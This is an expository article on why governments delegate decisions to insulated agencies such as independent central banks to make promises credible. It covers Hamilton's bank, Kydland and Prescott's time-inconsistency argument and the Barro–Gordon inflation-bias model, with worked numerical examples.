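# Delegation to insulated independent agencies as a credible commitment device

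## What it means to delegate a decision in order to be believed

Governments often hand decisions to bodies they do not run. An independent central bank sets interest rates, and a utility commission sets the price an electricity company may charge. In both cases elected politicians have given up a power they could have kept, and made it hard for themselves to take it back or direct the new body. Economists and political scientists have argued since the late 1970s that politicians do this partly because people would not otherwise believe their promises. A government that promises low inflation, or fair treatment for investors, may later find it convenient to break its promise. Workers, lenders and investors know this and protect themselves in advance. The promise is easier to believe if the decision belongs to someone who does not face the same temptation and does not take orders from the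 government.

The United States has had independent regulatory agencies for a long time. In Europe, they spread very rapidly from the end of the 1980s, as governments sold state monopolies and opened markets to competition, according to Gilardi's *The Same, But Different* (2007). Governments in Europe and elsewhere also gave their central banks more independence. In the mid-1990s, Debelle and Fischer's *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be* listed Chile, France, Mexico, New Zealand and Venezuela among the countries that had recently done so.

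### Promises and incentives

The principal is the person or body that hands over a decision, here usually a government, a legislature or the voters. The agent is whoever makes the decision instead. Most democratic government works by delegation, from voters to legislators, from legislators to ministers and from ministers to officials. Thatcher and Stone Sweet (2002), in *Theory and Practice of Delegation to Non-Majoritarian Institutions*, use "delegation" more narrowly, to mean a decision in public law that moves policymaking from elected politicians to an institution that voters do not elect and politicians do not manage.

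A commitment is an arrangement that makes departing from an announced plan either impossible or not worth the consequences. Barro (1984), in *Rules versus Discretion*, likens it to a binding contract, which specifies in advance what someone will do and may let the action depend on outside events. Under discretion, a policymaker chooses the best action at each moment without binding himself to any later one. He promises only to do whatever suits his aims when the time comes, and Barro remarks that such a promise is easy to enforce.

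Even competent and well-meaning policymakers may want the power to make binding promises. The older case for binding policymakers rested on doubts about their competence or motives, and Barro credits the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott with changing this view in 1977. Policymakers may want this power because some plans are time-inconsistent, meaning that their makers will later want to depart from them even if nothing unforeseen happens and their aims stay the same. Credibility is the degree to which others expect a promise to hold and act on that expectation. Time-inconsistent plans lack it because other people can foresee that the makers will want to depart from them.

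Economists usually assume here that people have rational expectations. This means people forecast policy from the policymaker's incentives, not from announcements, and their forecasts are right on average. If a finance minister would gain from surprise inflation, wage bargainers and lenders will allow for it in advance.

Passing a law is the obvious way for a government to bind itself, but laws may not be hard enough to change. Barro's example is the Gold Standard Act, which in 1933 failed to protect Americans who held gold or had written contracts in gold. Majone (1998), in *The Regulatory State and its Legitimacy Problems*, regards this weakness as inherent in democracy, because a legislature cannot bind its successor and so any policy can be reversed after the next election. He adds that a government can sometimes use force at home when people don't believe its commitments, but can hardly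 do so with investors and governments abroad. Politicians turned to another remedy, delegating the decision to someone else, long before anyone had modelled it.

### The early American banks

During the Revolutionary War, the Continental Congress printed so much money to pay for the fighting that its currency became almost worthless. In May 1780 George Washington, fearing mutiny in the ranks, wrote to ask for a remedy. Chief Justice John Roberts retells the episode in the opening pages of *Trump v. Cook* (2026), in which the Supreme Court declined to lift an order keeping a governor of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, in office while she contests her dismissal. Roberts writes that Congress realised it would have to "tie its own hands" and place the power to create money elsewhere.

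It placed the power in the Bank of North America, which the government and private investors owned jointly. The directors answered only to the private stockholders but had the public task of maintaining a sound currency. Roberts judges that the arrangement worked. He cites Thomas Paine, who wrote in 1786 that the bank had been necessary because the treasury had no money and the government no credit. Paine was defending the bank at the time, so he was not neutral. The bank did not last long as a national institution. It accepted state charters in 1782, and its national charter lapsed in 1789.

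Alexander Hamilton, the first Treasury secretary, gave the fullest statement of this reasoning a year later in *Report on a National Bank*. He argued that when a government issues its own paper money, only its own discretion limits the amount. A bank that must pay coin for its notes on demand faces an outside limit, because people return the notes they don't want to hold. He cared just as much about who ran the bank. Under public directors, people would suspect that the government's need for money was influencing the bank's decisions, and in an emergency, under a weak or over-hopeful administration, they would be right. He called this suspicion a "canker" on the bank's credit and thought it would do the most damage in crises, when the country most needed a sound bank. He thought it would be "little less than a miracle" if a government that had the bank's credit at its disposal never abused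 it. O'Malley's *1790* quotes another line from the report, in which the government shows its wisdom by "never trusting itself" with so seductive a device.

In this argument, suspicion alone is enough to do the harm. Even honest public directors would have been suspected, because outsiders could not know that they would stay honest under pressure. Hamilton therefore wanted directors whose own money was at stake, and his plan called for twenty-five, all stockholders. The government could subscribe up to two million of the bank's ten million dollars of capital and share in the profits, but it would have no part in directing the bank. The bank could not lend the United States more than fifty thousand dollars unless a law authorised the loan. The Treasury could only call for statements of the bank's position, as often as once a week, and inspect the general accounts behind them.

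The government kept one means of control over the First Bank of the United States. The bank's charter would expire, and Hamilton expected the hope of renewal to keep it on good behaviour. That control turned out to be stronger than he may have wished. Congress let the twenty-year charter of 1791 expire in 1811. After a period of financial instability, it chartered a Second Bank in 1816, with the president choosing only five of the twenty-five directors. In 1832 President Andrew Jackson vetoed the bill to extend that bank's charter.

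In *Trump v. Cook*, the Supreme Court's justices disagreed about how closely these banks resembled a modern central bank. The majority described them as a watchdog over state banks and the economy, while Justice Clarence Thomas contended in dissent that, unlike the Federal Reserve, they served no regulatory function. The dispute bears on whether the Federal Reserve is their legal successor, but not on the reason for keeping politicians out of the boardroom.

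### Two reasons to delegate

Expertise alone does not explain why a government should have no say over the bankers it hires. Thatcher and Stone Sweet list four things that politicians hope to gain from delegation: expert knowledge, quicker and better-adapted rules, someone else to take the blame for unpopular policies, and promises that people believe. Majone thinks the last is now the main one. He points out that legislators can write very detailed tax law when they want to, and can hire experts without giving them any power. Saving time and avoiding blame are real benefits, but they do not explain why European governments seldom created independent bodies in the past and often did so by the 1990s. He attributes the change to a growing need for credibility, because economies had become more interdependent and newly privatised utilities needed investors, who could not remove their pipes and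 power lines if the government later acted against their interests.

This is an argument by elimination, and it leaves some room for other causes. Thatcher and Stone Sweet caution that the existence of a need explains almost nothing about how politicians came to see delegation as the answer to it. Institutional forms also spread from country to country, and local history shapes which of them a government will consider.

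Still, delegating to get help differs sharply from delegating to be believed, because it changes whom the principal should appoint. A minister who lacks time or knowledge wants an agent who shares her aims and will do what she would have done. Gilardi calls this the "ally principle". A related maxim is that a principal who has little control over the agent beforehand should monitor the agent more closely afterwards.

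A principal whose word people doubt has to give up both the maxim of choosing an ally and the maxim of supervising closely. People doubt a government's promise when it could gain at once by breaking the promise after others have believed it. An ally would feel the same temptation, and outsiders would foresee this. Close supervision, with a power to correct the agent, would return the decision to the people whose promise was in doubt. So the agent must want something different from the government when the moment comes, and must also be able to refuse. Majone (2000) makes the point about differing preferences for central banks, where a commitment to low inflation becomes believable because the delegate sees less value than the politicians do in inflating after the fact.

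*A Theory of Trustees, and Other Thoughts* (Rasmusen 1998) in effect offers a test for distinguishing ordinary delegation from delegation meant to make a commitment believable. The problems that economists usually study between principals and agents, such as shirking, would disappear if the principal knew everything the agent knows. Full information would not remove the government's problem with an independent central bank, because the government cannot dismiss the bank even when it knows that the bank is keeping interest rates high.

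If this is right, agencies created for credibility should be under looser control than agencies created for convenience. Thatcher and Stone Sweet predict that the more a principal wants to bind itself, the more power it will hand over and the weaker its means of correcting the agent afterwards will be. Franchino (2002) examined 601 provisions of European Union legislation that gave powers to the European Commission, the Union's executive, and sorted them by whether the motive seemed to be efficiency or credibility. To his surprise, statutory constraints were more common where the motive seemed to be credibility. The theory could still be right, because a constraint set in advance differs from a power to intervene later, and a legislature that wants people to believe in a policy may well specify it in detail and then not intervene. But the finding does mean that one cannot infer the motive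 for delegation from how tightly an agency is constrained.

### Agents and trustees

The word "agent" poorly describes a body whose value lies in its ability to say no. Rasmusen proposes "trustee" instead. In law, a settlor gives a trustee control of property, and the trustee must use it for the good of a beneficiary. A father who puts ten thousand dollars in trust for his son's education cannot ordinarily take the money back, and the son cannot insist on spending it on something else. Rasmusen thinks a trust binds better than a contract, which both parties can agree to waive, and better than a bare promise, which courts generally will not enforce. For an independent central bank, the elected government is the settlor, the citizens are the beneficiaries, and the property in trust is the power to inflate the currency. Rasmusen classed the central banks of the United States and Germany as trustees,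 but he classed Turkey's, when he wrote, as an agent that carried out the government's orders.

Majone also arrived at the term "trustee" through his work on the European Union. Thatcher and Stone Sweet quote his phrase that "a trustee is an agent and something more", meaning that the principal has transferred the power more or less completely and permanently, often to a body that then governs the principal too. One institution can be both trustee and agent. The European Commission acts as a trustee when it enforces competition rules, because that power comes from the treaty, which the member states cannot easily change, but it is closer to an agent when it applies ordinary legislation. *Nonmajoritarian Institutions and the Limits of Democratic Governance* (Majone 2001) argues that the fiduciary principle, the trustee's duty to act in the interest of others, should be central to how such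 bodies are governed.

The distinction implies that a change of government should alter an agent's decisions a good deal and a trustee's rather little. But Thatcher and Stone Sweet concede that no one has found the exact point at which an agent becomes a trustee. The legal analogy is also weak in one respect, because courts enforce private trusts, while a legislature that has set up a central bank by ordinary law can usually repeal that law. Even private trusts, Rasmusen notes, can generally be ended if the settlors and beneficiaries all agree.

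An agency is therefore a trustee to the extent that it is insulated by legal and practical barriers that keep a principal from directing, replacing or defunding it. Governors of the Federal Reserve serve staggered fourteen-year terms, the president may remove them only for cause, and the Federal Reserve sets its own budget. The European Central Bank has stronger protection because its status rests on a treaty. Majone observes that, with minor exceptions, changing that status requires the unanimous consent of the member states.

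### Freedom over ends and freedom over means

An agency can be safe from dismissal and still have little to decide. Debelle and Fischer distinguish goal independence, the freedom to choose the aims of policy, from instrument independence, the freedom to choose the means to an aim that others have set. A central bank with goal independence could choose to put steady output ahead of steady prices. The Reserve Bank of New Zealand had only instrument independence, because it chose its own methods but a contract with the government specified its goals precisely. A bank ordered to make the money stock grow at a given rate would have neither kind of independence, apart from some technical choices about how to achieve that rate.

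Debelle and Fischer favoured the New Zealand pattern. Bringing inflation down quickly can mean a deeper recession, and they did not think that a central bank isolated from political pressure should decide alone how deep a recession to accept in order to lower inflation faster. They wanted the bank to have a clear mandate and to answer for its actions. This fits the credibility argument, because people doubt the promise to stick to the aim. A government can publish the aim itself and still be believed, so long as it cannot quietly interfere with the means.

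In *Central Bank Independence in Retrospect* (Reserve Bank of Australia, 2017), Guy Debelle points out that time inconsistency is a reason for commitment, but that commitment does not by itself require an independent agency. Technicians with no freedom of either kind could apply a fixed rule mechanically. The case for independence begins when the rule has to adapt to events that nobody listed beforehand. A rule can allow exceptions, but Barro warns that outsiders struggle to tell a real exception from a broken promise, and that a policymaker who has let inflation rise will be inclined to blame an emergency. Someone has to judge whether the exception is real, and people will more readily accept that judgement from a body that has nothing to gain from claiming an emergency.

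## Kydland and Prescott: why the best plan stops being best

Before 1977, economists who wanted to bind policymakers to a rule had trouble answering the objection that a policymaker with full discretion could follow a good rule anyway, and could drop it when something better turned up. Fischer (1988), in *Rules Versus Discretion in Monetary Policy*, calls this a logical weakness in Milton Friedman's case for a fixed rate of money growth.

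Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, answered the objection. They showed that a policymaker who picks the best action at every moment can get worse results than one who has no choice, even if he understands the economy perfectly and everyone agrees on the aims. They had originally been trying to apply optimal control theory, the mathematics engineers use to steer a rocket, to an economy in which people have rational expectations. They write that further thought, prompted largely by criticism from the economist Christopher Sims, led them to their "radical conclusions".

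### The argument step by step

Control theory suits a system like a rocket, whose present state depends only on the past. But an economy's present state also depends on what people expect the government to do in the future. A firm deciding whether to build a factory, for example, has to guess how the government will tax factories in ten years.

Suppose the government announces the plan that is best for everyone, and the plan includes low future taxes on factories. If firms believe it, they build. Once the factories are standing, no tax decision can change how many were built. The main reason for keeping the tax low has gone, so a government choosing the best policy from that point on will raise it. Firms can work this out beforehand, so they build fewer factories, and the country ends up with high taxes and little investment. Firms don't need to forecast perfectly for this to happen. Kydland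 and Prescott assume only that people have some idea of how policymakers will respond to changing conditions.

Kydland and Prescott call a policy "consistent" if, at each date, it is the best choice given what people have already done and that later policymakers will choose in the same way. Discretion produces the consistent policy, but the best plan is usually different and therefore time-inconsistent.

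The formal version needs only two periods. Let x₁ and x₂ stand for what private people do in each period, and p₁ and p₂ for the government's policies. Everyone accepts a single measure of social welfare, S, which depends on all four. People's first choice, x₁ = X₁(p₁, p₂), depends on the policy they expect in the second period. Their second choice, x₂ = X₂(x₁, p₁, p₂), depends also on what they did in the first. A policymaker who waits until the second period to choose p₂ takes x₁ as fixed and satisfies this condition:

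∂S/∂p₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂p₂) = 0

A policymaker who chooses p₂ at the start, and cannot change it, satisfies a longer one:

∂S/∂p₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂p₂) + (∂X₁/∂p₂)[∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂x₁)] = 0

The extra term is the product of two factors. One, ∂X₁/∂p₂, is the effect of the expected later policy on people's earlier choice. The other, in square brackets, is the effect of that choice on welfare, both directly and through what people do afterwards. By the second period people have already made the earlier choice, so the policymaker drops the term. Discretion gives the best result only if the term is zero.

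Kydland and Prescott stress that the policymaker takes the entire future into account, so short-sightedness does not cause the problem. He ignores how people's expectations of his decision influenced their earlier choices, and he has no reason to consider this because those choices have already been made.

### Flood plains and patents

Kydland and Prescott illustrate the argument with houses on a flood plain. It would be best if nobody built there, but once the houses exist, it is best to protect them with dams and levees. People know this, so they build there, and the army engineers then build the dams and levees.

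An invented example shows how everyone can lose. Suppose each of a hundred families would gain $30,000 from living on the flood plain if their house stayed dry. Floods would do $80,000 of damage to an unprotected house. Protection costs $50,000 per house, which the government raises by taxing all the families equally. The houses should not be built, because the gain from living there is less than either the damage or the cost of protection. Once a house stands, though, spending $50,000 to prevent $80,000 of damage makes sense. A family that expects this protection gains $30,000 by building and adds only $500 to its own tax bill. All hundred families therefore build, each pays $50,000 in tax, and each is $20,000 worse off than if nobody had built. If the government could bind itself to refuse protection, no family would build, because building would mean losing $50,000, and the government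 would never have to carry out the refusal.

A law against building on the flood plain would also solve the problem, and Kydland and Prescott note that their example assumes there is no such law. A government that can control the private choice directly needs no promise about its own later conduct, but such control is easier over houses than over saving or invention.

Hsiao (2023), in *Sea Level Rise and Urban Adaptation in Jakarta*, studies a present-day case in Jakarta, where the government has proposed a sea wall against worsening floods. In his model, developers and residents consider flood risk when deciding where to build and live. Government intervention weakens their reason to leave the coast and limits migration inland even over the long run. Incentives to move inland reduce the problem. Jakarta is a harder case than an empty flood plain because millions of people already live there.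 Refusing to protect them would be cruel, and a threat to do so would be hard to believe. Even if the wall is built, it will need maintenance, and The Jakarta Post's *The giant sea wall project* (2026) mentions concerns about who will pay that large bill.

Patents work in much the same way. Once someone has invented a new product, society gains most by letting everyone copy it. A government that reasoned like this every time would never protect a patent, and inventors would stop investing. Kydland and Prescott remark that few people would take such a policy seriously. Economists instead compare rules, such as how long a patent should last, and weigh the encouragement to inventors against the cost of monopoly. Kydland and Prescott thought economists should reason about inflation and unemployment in the same way. They argued that choosing the best policy at each moment was "equally absurd"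 there and would produce too much inflation without reducing unemployment.

### Taxing capital that already exists

The clearest example came three years later in Fischer's *Dynamic inconsistency, cooperation and the benevolent dissembling government* (1980), which examined a government that taxes both capital and wages. Chari's *Time Consistency and Optimal Policy Design* (1988) gives a simple version. Households start with a stock of goods, which they can consume at once or store, and stored goods grow. Later the households work, and the government must tax stored goods and wages to pay for a fixed amount of spending. A tax on wages discourages work, so the government wants to keep it low.

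Suppose 100 units of stored goods grow to 125, and the government needs 150. If it can fix its tax rates before anyone decides whether to save, it will tax stored goods at 20 percent. That raises 25 units and leaves savers with the 100 they started with. Saving is then no worse than consuming at once, and Chari assumes that people who are indifferent between the two will save. The government raises the other 125 units by taxing wages.

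If the government instead sets its taxes after people have saved, it will take all 125 units of stored goods and collect only 25 from wages. Even a government that cares only about its citizens would do this, because the stored goods cannot shrink in response to the tax, while a lower tax on wages encourages people to work. Households expect this, so they consume their 100 units at the start, and the government has to raise the full 150 from wages. Households get the same 100 units of goods in either case, but without commitment they bear 25 more in wage taxes, which discourage work.

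Kydland and Prescott saw the same problem in the energy politics of their day. Some people wanted to tax away the "excessive" profits of oil companies, and argued, correctly, that the tax could not affect past investment. But the tax would lead investors to expect more like it and put less money into finding new oil. Kydland and Prescott suspected that fear of future price controls was already holding investment back, though they offered no data.

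### Good intentions and fixed aims

Kydland and Prescott write that the reason to deny policymakers discretion is "not that they are stupid or evil". In a later paper, *A Competitive Theory of Fluctuations* (1980), they observe that the problem remains even when the government's only aim is the welfare of a representative citizen.

Officials can also end up with a worse policy without planning to deceive anyone. In their 1977 paper, Kydland and Prescott simulated a government that uses an investment tax credit to stabilize an industry. Its economists estimate how firms invest, and it adopts the policy that would be best if firms kept behaving that way. Firms then adjust to the new policy, the economists revise their estimates, and the government recalculates. The process usually settled on a policy that was worse than some simple alternative, typically by a substantial amount. In one run,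 the first two rounds of revision helped, but the industry later became worse off than if the government had left the credit alone. In another, the process never settled, and the swings grew larger with each round. Kydland and Prescott chose the parameter values for these runs, so the results show that such outcomes are possible but not how common they are.

Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, points out that the households in these models have symmetric but not identical interests. On the flood plain, each family wants its own house protected while the others build somewhere else. The government's aims do not conflict with those of its citizens, but the citizens are not acting as a team, which is why a promise that would benefit all of them is needed.

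In the 1950s the economist Robert Strotz studied an older kind of inconsistency, in which a person makes a plan and later wants to change it because his tastes have changed. He may intend to start saving in January, but when January comes he would rather spend. Chari notes that if this person's tastes stayed the same, a plan that was best at the start would remain best. In Kydland and Prescott's argument tastes do stay the same, and the problem arises because there is more than one decision maker. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, in *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), explains that Strotz's inconsistency lies in preferences and Kydland and Prescott's in constraints. When the government first makes its plan, it has to allow for how people will react. Once they have reacted, that constraint is gone. The government's problem therefore depends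 on people acting on forecasts of its policy, while Strotz's can arise with only one person involved.

The argument also holds when the same government stays in power. That government breaks its own promise even though its goals haven't changed, whereas a newly elected government may break its predecessor's promises because it has different goals.

### How general the problem is

Looking back after 25 years, Stokey reduced the problem to two conditions. People's expectations of future policy must affect what they do now, and what they do now must help or harm others (an external effect). Her examples are patents, taxes on capital, default on government debt, disaster relief and monetary policy.

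Her two ingredients match the two parts of the term that the discretionary policymaker drops. If expectations don't matter, ∂X₁/∂p₂ is zero. If each household bears all the consequences of its own choice, it has already adjusted that choice until a small change would make no difference, so the square bracket is zero. In each of the examples, the choice also affects other people. A family on the flood plain passes nearly all the cost of protection to other taxpayers. An inventor benefits people who never paid for the research. A household that saves adds to the stock the government can tax, which spares other households some of the tax on wages.

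Removing the external effect should therefore remove the problem, and in Fischer's tax model it does. Tesfatsion (1986), in *Time inconsistency of benevolent government*, reports Fischer's finding that the government keeps to its plan if it can rely solely on taxes that do not distort behaviour, such as a fixed sum per person, because it then gains nothing by seizing capital. Few governments can raise all their money this way, so the exception is small in practice. But it shows that the temptation to tax capital comes from the harm done by the other taxes, and that not every plan has this problem.

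The theory also gives little indication of how much of the world's bad policy it explains. Stokey thinks that many of the biggest blunders came from incompetence or pressure from special interests. She adds that a government that deals with the same public year after year may keep to its plan to protect its reputation.

### Simple rules and slow changes

Kydland and Prescott recommended rules. They thought it safest not to attempt active stabilisation until economists had a tested theory of booms and recessions, and to rely until then on policies such as constant growth of the money supply and constant tax rates. Once economists had such a theory, Kydland and Prescott thought they should use it to compare rules and pick one that worked well. A rule could let tax rates vary with economic conditions, as they made clear in their 1980 paper, but it had to be simple enough for the public to notice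 when a policymaker departed from it.

Kydland and Prescott also wanted rules to be slow to change except in emergencies. They suggested that Congress could legislate monetary and fiscal rules that would take effect only after two years. In Chari's model, a delay helps because the government must set next period's tax before people decide how much to save for that period, so it has to take into account how the tax will affect their saving. He warns that the delay works this well only because capital in his model does not last from one period to the next. A factory that lasts thirty years, for example, is still exposed to a tax announced two years ahead.

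Kydland and Prescott suggested that the same reasoning could apply to a constitution. A majority of workers might choose to limit their own power to seize the wealth of capitalists, because capitalists who felt safe would save more, and the extra capital would raise wages.

Stokey gives a different reason for simple rules, closer to the old worry about bad policymakers. In her model, far-sighted and short-sighted governments take office at random. Short-sighted governments tax capital heavily whenever they need money, so far-sighted ones have to offer savers better terms to keep them investing. A legal cap on the capital tax is a little worse than discretion if every government is far-sighted. In her numerical example, the cap is better once the chance of a short-sighted government exceeds 40 percent. That figure depends on the values she chose, but the cap does little harm under a far-sighted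 government because it preserves the incentive to invest, the source of most of the benefit.

A simple rule can do much more harm in monetary policy. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences notes that a fixed inflation rate or exchange rate leaves little room to respond to unforeseen events, and that the resulting swings in output may make such a rule worse than discretion. Congress could also repeal the two-year delay, like any other law. Other economists, not Kydland and Prescott, later proposed handing the decisions to an independent agency.

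## The Barro–Gordon model of inflation bias

Kydland and Prescott used a short example about prices and jobs to argue that discretion leads to too much inflation. In *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural Rate Model* (1983), Barro and Gordon developed the example into a theory of why governments inflate. In their model, people have rational expectations and discretion causes inflation bias, which is extra average inflation with no lasting gain in output or jobs.

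### The two equations

The version below uses output where Barro and Gordon used unemployment, and is close to one that Fischer gives. The first equation describes the economy:

y = (π − πᵉ) + ε

Here y is the output gap, the percentage by which output is above or below its normal level. Inflation is π, and πᵉ is the inflation people expected when they agreed on wages. The last term, ε, is a shock such as a jump in the price of oil, and it averages zero. If inflation turns out one point higher than people expected, output rises one percent above normal. Firms and workers have already agreed on wages in money terms, so an unexpected rise in prices makes labour cheaper and firms hire more. Inflation that everyone foresaw doesn't have this effect, because wages already reflect it. Economists call this relation an expectations-augmented Phillips curve.

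The second equation describes what the government wants:

L = ½[π² + λ(y − k)²]

L is the loss that the government tries to minimize, and society has the same aims. The first term is the loss from inflation, and the second is the loss from missing an output target k percent above the normal level. The weight λ (lambda) measures how much the government cares about output relative to inflation. Because of the squares, a miss twice as large is four times as bad. In the example, λ is 0.5 and k is 4, so the government would like output to be 4 percent above normal.

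People form their expectations first. The shock then occurs, the government sees it, and the government chooses inflation, which it can control exactly.

### Why people expect 2 percent

Under discretion, the government treats πᵉ as a fact it can no longer change. It raises inflation until one more point would cost as much as the extra output is worth, which means π = λ(k − y). Substituting the first equation for y gives its choice:

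π = λ(πᵉ + k − ε) / (1 + λ)

People know the government's aims, so they can work this out too. They cannot foresee the shock, so they assume its average value of zero. Their forecast is right on average only if πᵉ = λ(πᵉ + k) / (1 + λ), which simplifies to:

πᵉ = λk

In the example, this is 0.5 times 4, or 2 percent. Any lower forecast would prove too low. If people expected no inflation, the government would choose 1.33 percent, and if they expected 1.33 percent, it would choose 1.78 percent. It does what people expect only when they expect 2 percent. At that rate, the harm from another point of inflation and the benefit of the extra output would both be 2, so the government could still surprise people but has no reason to.

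The table compares this outcome with three others, all without a shock. The loss has no natural unit, so only the comparisons matter.

| Situation | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Output gap | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People believe a promise of zero inflation and the government breaks it | 0 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 2.67 |
| People believe the promise and the government keeps it | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
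| Discretion | 2 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| People expect 2 percent but the government delivers zero | 2 | 0 | −2 | 9 |

When the government promises zero inflation, is believed, and keeps its promise, the only loss comes from output, which is 4 percent below the target. Squaring 4 gives 16, and multiplying by the weight of 0.5 and the ½ in front gives a loss of 4. Under discretion, inflation adds a loss of 2 without raising output, for a total of 6.

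The policymaker's loss is lowest when it breaks a promise that people still believe. Inflation of 1.33 percent raises output by the same amount and reduces the shortfall to 2.67 percent. The inflation adds 0.89 to the loss, but the part from output falls from 4 to 1.78, so the total is 2.67. Keeping the promise would give a loss of 4, so the gain from breaking it is 1.33. Barro and Gordon (1983) call this gain the temptation in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, and they also examine whether fear of losing people's trust could outweigh it.

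In the last row, the government keeps inflation at zero when people expected 2 percent. Wages have risen too fast for stable prices, so output falls 2 percent below normal. The loss of 9 is the largest in the table, which shows that a zero-inflation policy can be worse in the short run than fully expected inflation if nobody believes the policy beforehand.

### Shocks, and how much the government cares

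With a shock ε, inflation under discretion is λk − λε/(1 + λ), and the output gap is ε/(1 + λ). If a shock would otherwise lower output by 3 percent, the government lets inflation rise from 2 to 3 percent, and output falls by only 2 percent. The ideal rule would keep this response but remove the constant 2 percent inflation. The government can soften the slump here because it acts after people have agreed on wages. In Barro and Gordon's first paper, the government knows no more than the public. It still inflates more when it expects high unemployment, but people foresee this, so unemployment does not fall.

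A government that cares more about output gets more inflation and no more output on average. If λ were 1 instead of 0.5, inflation would be 4 percent. Barro and Gordon conclude that a country whose people think inflation is fairly harmless will have a lot of it. They also admit that economists have no convincing explanation of why inflation is very harmful.

Urging officials to keep prices stable would not help, because under discretion they already make the best choice available to them. Barro and Gordon compare such urging to "advising firms to produce more output with given inputs".

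### Why a government might want more than normal output

Fischer calls the assumption that the target is above the normal level "crucial". If k is zero, the formula gives no inflation bias, whatever the value of λ.

Barro and Gordon's main justification is taxation. Income taxes and unemployment benefits make work less rewarding, so people work less than would be best for society. Someone deciding whether to take a job considers the take-home pay and ignores the tax that would go to everybody else. The government cannot solve this by abolishing taxes, because it has to fund its spending. Heavier taxes mean a larger k, so in this model bigger government leads to higher inflation. Powerful unions can have a similar effect if they push wages so high that firms hire fewer people.

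Governments can also gain from surprise inflation even if it does not raise employment. It reduces the real value of cash and of government bonds that pay fixed sums of money, and so works like the tax on goods that people have already stored. Barro and Gordon put the US public debt in 1981 at about $1 trillion. A surprise of one percentage point would have reduced its real value by about $10 billion, more than the $8 billion the government received from creating money that year. In the example, λk, the value of the first small surprise, could come from revenue as well as from jobs.

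Lenders foresee this too and demand higher interest rates. Barro infers that a larger public debt should raise inflation and that bonds whose payments rise with prices should lower it. But he and Gordon point out that such bonds could also raise inflation, because they may make it less painful and so weaken the government's reasons for avoiding it.

Elections may also create a temptation to inflate. Fischer notes that a government that may lose office at the next election may care less about the distant future than the public does. It may therefore want a boom now, even if the inflation that follows leaves the country worse off overall. The loss function then describes the government's aims rather than society's. This matters for delegation because elections tempt mainly the officials who have to win them, whereas the harm done by taxes could tempt any official who cares about the public.

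### Whether central bankers aim too high

The economists Alan Blinder, who was vice chairman of the Federal Reserve in the mid-1990s, and Bennett McCallum deny that central bankers behave like the government in this model. They argue first that central bankers aim only for normal output, so k is zero. They add that even a central banker who would like a boom can see that repeated attempts to create one bring only inflation, and can choose not to surprise people. Blinder (2006), in *Monetary Policy Today*, considered the debate about inflation bias to be over, though he allowed that others might disagree. The loss function he described as standard in academic work by then had an output target equal to the normal level.

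Some historical evidence supports this reply. Fischer observed in 1988 that central banks in Germany, Japan and Switzerland had kept inflation low despite having discretion. He also noted that Britain and the United States had let prices fall after major wars to return to their old gold parities. A theory in which discretion always produces inflation cannot explain these cases without further assumptions. Germany's central bank was independent, so its low inflation also fits the argument for delegation, but Japan's central bank was formally subordinate to the finance ministry at the time.

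The argument that a central banker can simply decline to inflate is less convincing by itself. When people already expect 2 percent inflation, delivering zero causes a recession and a loss of 9 instead of 6. A central banker with the aims in the model would accept this only if she thought people would then expect lower inflation and she valued the resulting gains. She would then be relying on her reputation, which the basic model leaves out. If she declines for any other reason, her aims differ from those in the model. Real central bankers may well have different aims or take a longer view, but wage bargainers still need some reason to believe that they do.

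Blinder's experience also came from inside an independent central bank, and his 2006 paper explicitly assumes that the central bank is independent. If officials at such a bank do not want a boom, delegation may be working as intended. The relevant k is that of whoever can direct the bank. A finance minister facing an election may want a boom even if every central bank official is content with normal output. Fischer reports Milton Friedman's complaint that public opinion and political pressure had swayed the Federal Reserve.

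In the same paper, Blinder himself gives a reason for aiming higher. He asks why a central bank should regard low unemployment as harmful, and doubts that the United States was any worse off when unemployment fell to 3.9 percent in the late 1990s. He adds that if firms have market power, output is systematically too low and raising it would be a gain. This kind of distortion gives a benevolent government a positive k.

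Blinder also relays the economist Alex Cukierman's warning that the bias returns if the central bank treats low unemployment as less bad than high unemployment. An invented example shows how this can happen even when k is zero and no one is aiming for output above normal. In it, the central bank minds slumps but not booms, and must choose inflation before it knows whether a shock will raise or lower output by 2 percent, with equal chances of each. A little surprise inflation would soften a slump, and in a boom the extra output would do no harm. With λ at 0.5, the central bank chooses inflation of 0.5 percent. People expect this, so the slumps are no milder. The bias is smaller than in the main example.

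### A bias that works through investors

Sun (2026), in *Risk Capacity and Optimal Monetary Policy*, finds another reason for a central bank to want surprise inflation. Investors who are more willing to bear risk borrow from cautious savers to buy capital such as shares in companies. Unexpected inflation reduces the real value of the investors' debts and so moves wealth to them from the savers. The investors put more of any extra wealth into risky assets than the savers would have. This lowers the risk premium, the extra return investors demand for holding risky assets, and companies invest more.

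A benevolent central bank would value this because investors in Sun's model bear too little risk. An investor who buys more capital slightly lowers the risk premium for everyone else but ignores that benefit. The central bank therefore has a reason to inflate once people have chosen their portfolios. Risk-tolerant investors foresee the inflation, so they borrow less or demand more compensation. The country ends up with higher inflation, higher risk premiums and less investment than if the central bank could commit. The extra inflation is proportional to the variance across investors in the share of an additional dollar they put into risky assets.

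Sun's result weakens the claim that a central bank has no temptation to inflate once it stops aiming for extra jobs. But the central bank in this model must still value the gain enough to pursue it, so the reply that officials can decline to inflate applies here too. Outsiders would also struggle to tell whether a central bank was inflating for this purpose, since the same policy raises output in the short run.

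### The inflation of the 1970s and its fall

Barro and Gordon wanted to explain what governments actually do. In their theory, inflation should rise when a country gives up a constraint such as the gold standard or possibly a fixed exchange rate. The postwar system of fixed exchange rates collapsed in the early 1970s. Inflation should also rise with the normal rate of unemployment, because they assume that the government's unemployment target rises by less, which widens the gap between the target and the normal rate. They noted that normal unemployment in the United States had risen significantly over the previous ten to fifteen years. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences credits the theory with explaining why many countries seemed trapped in high inflation even though their governments and central banks kept promising to reduce it.

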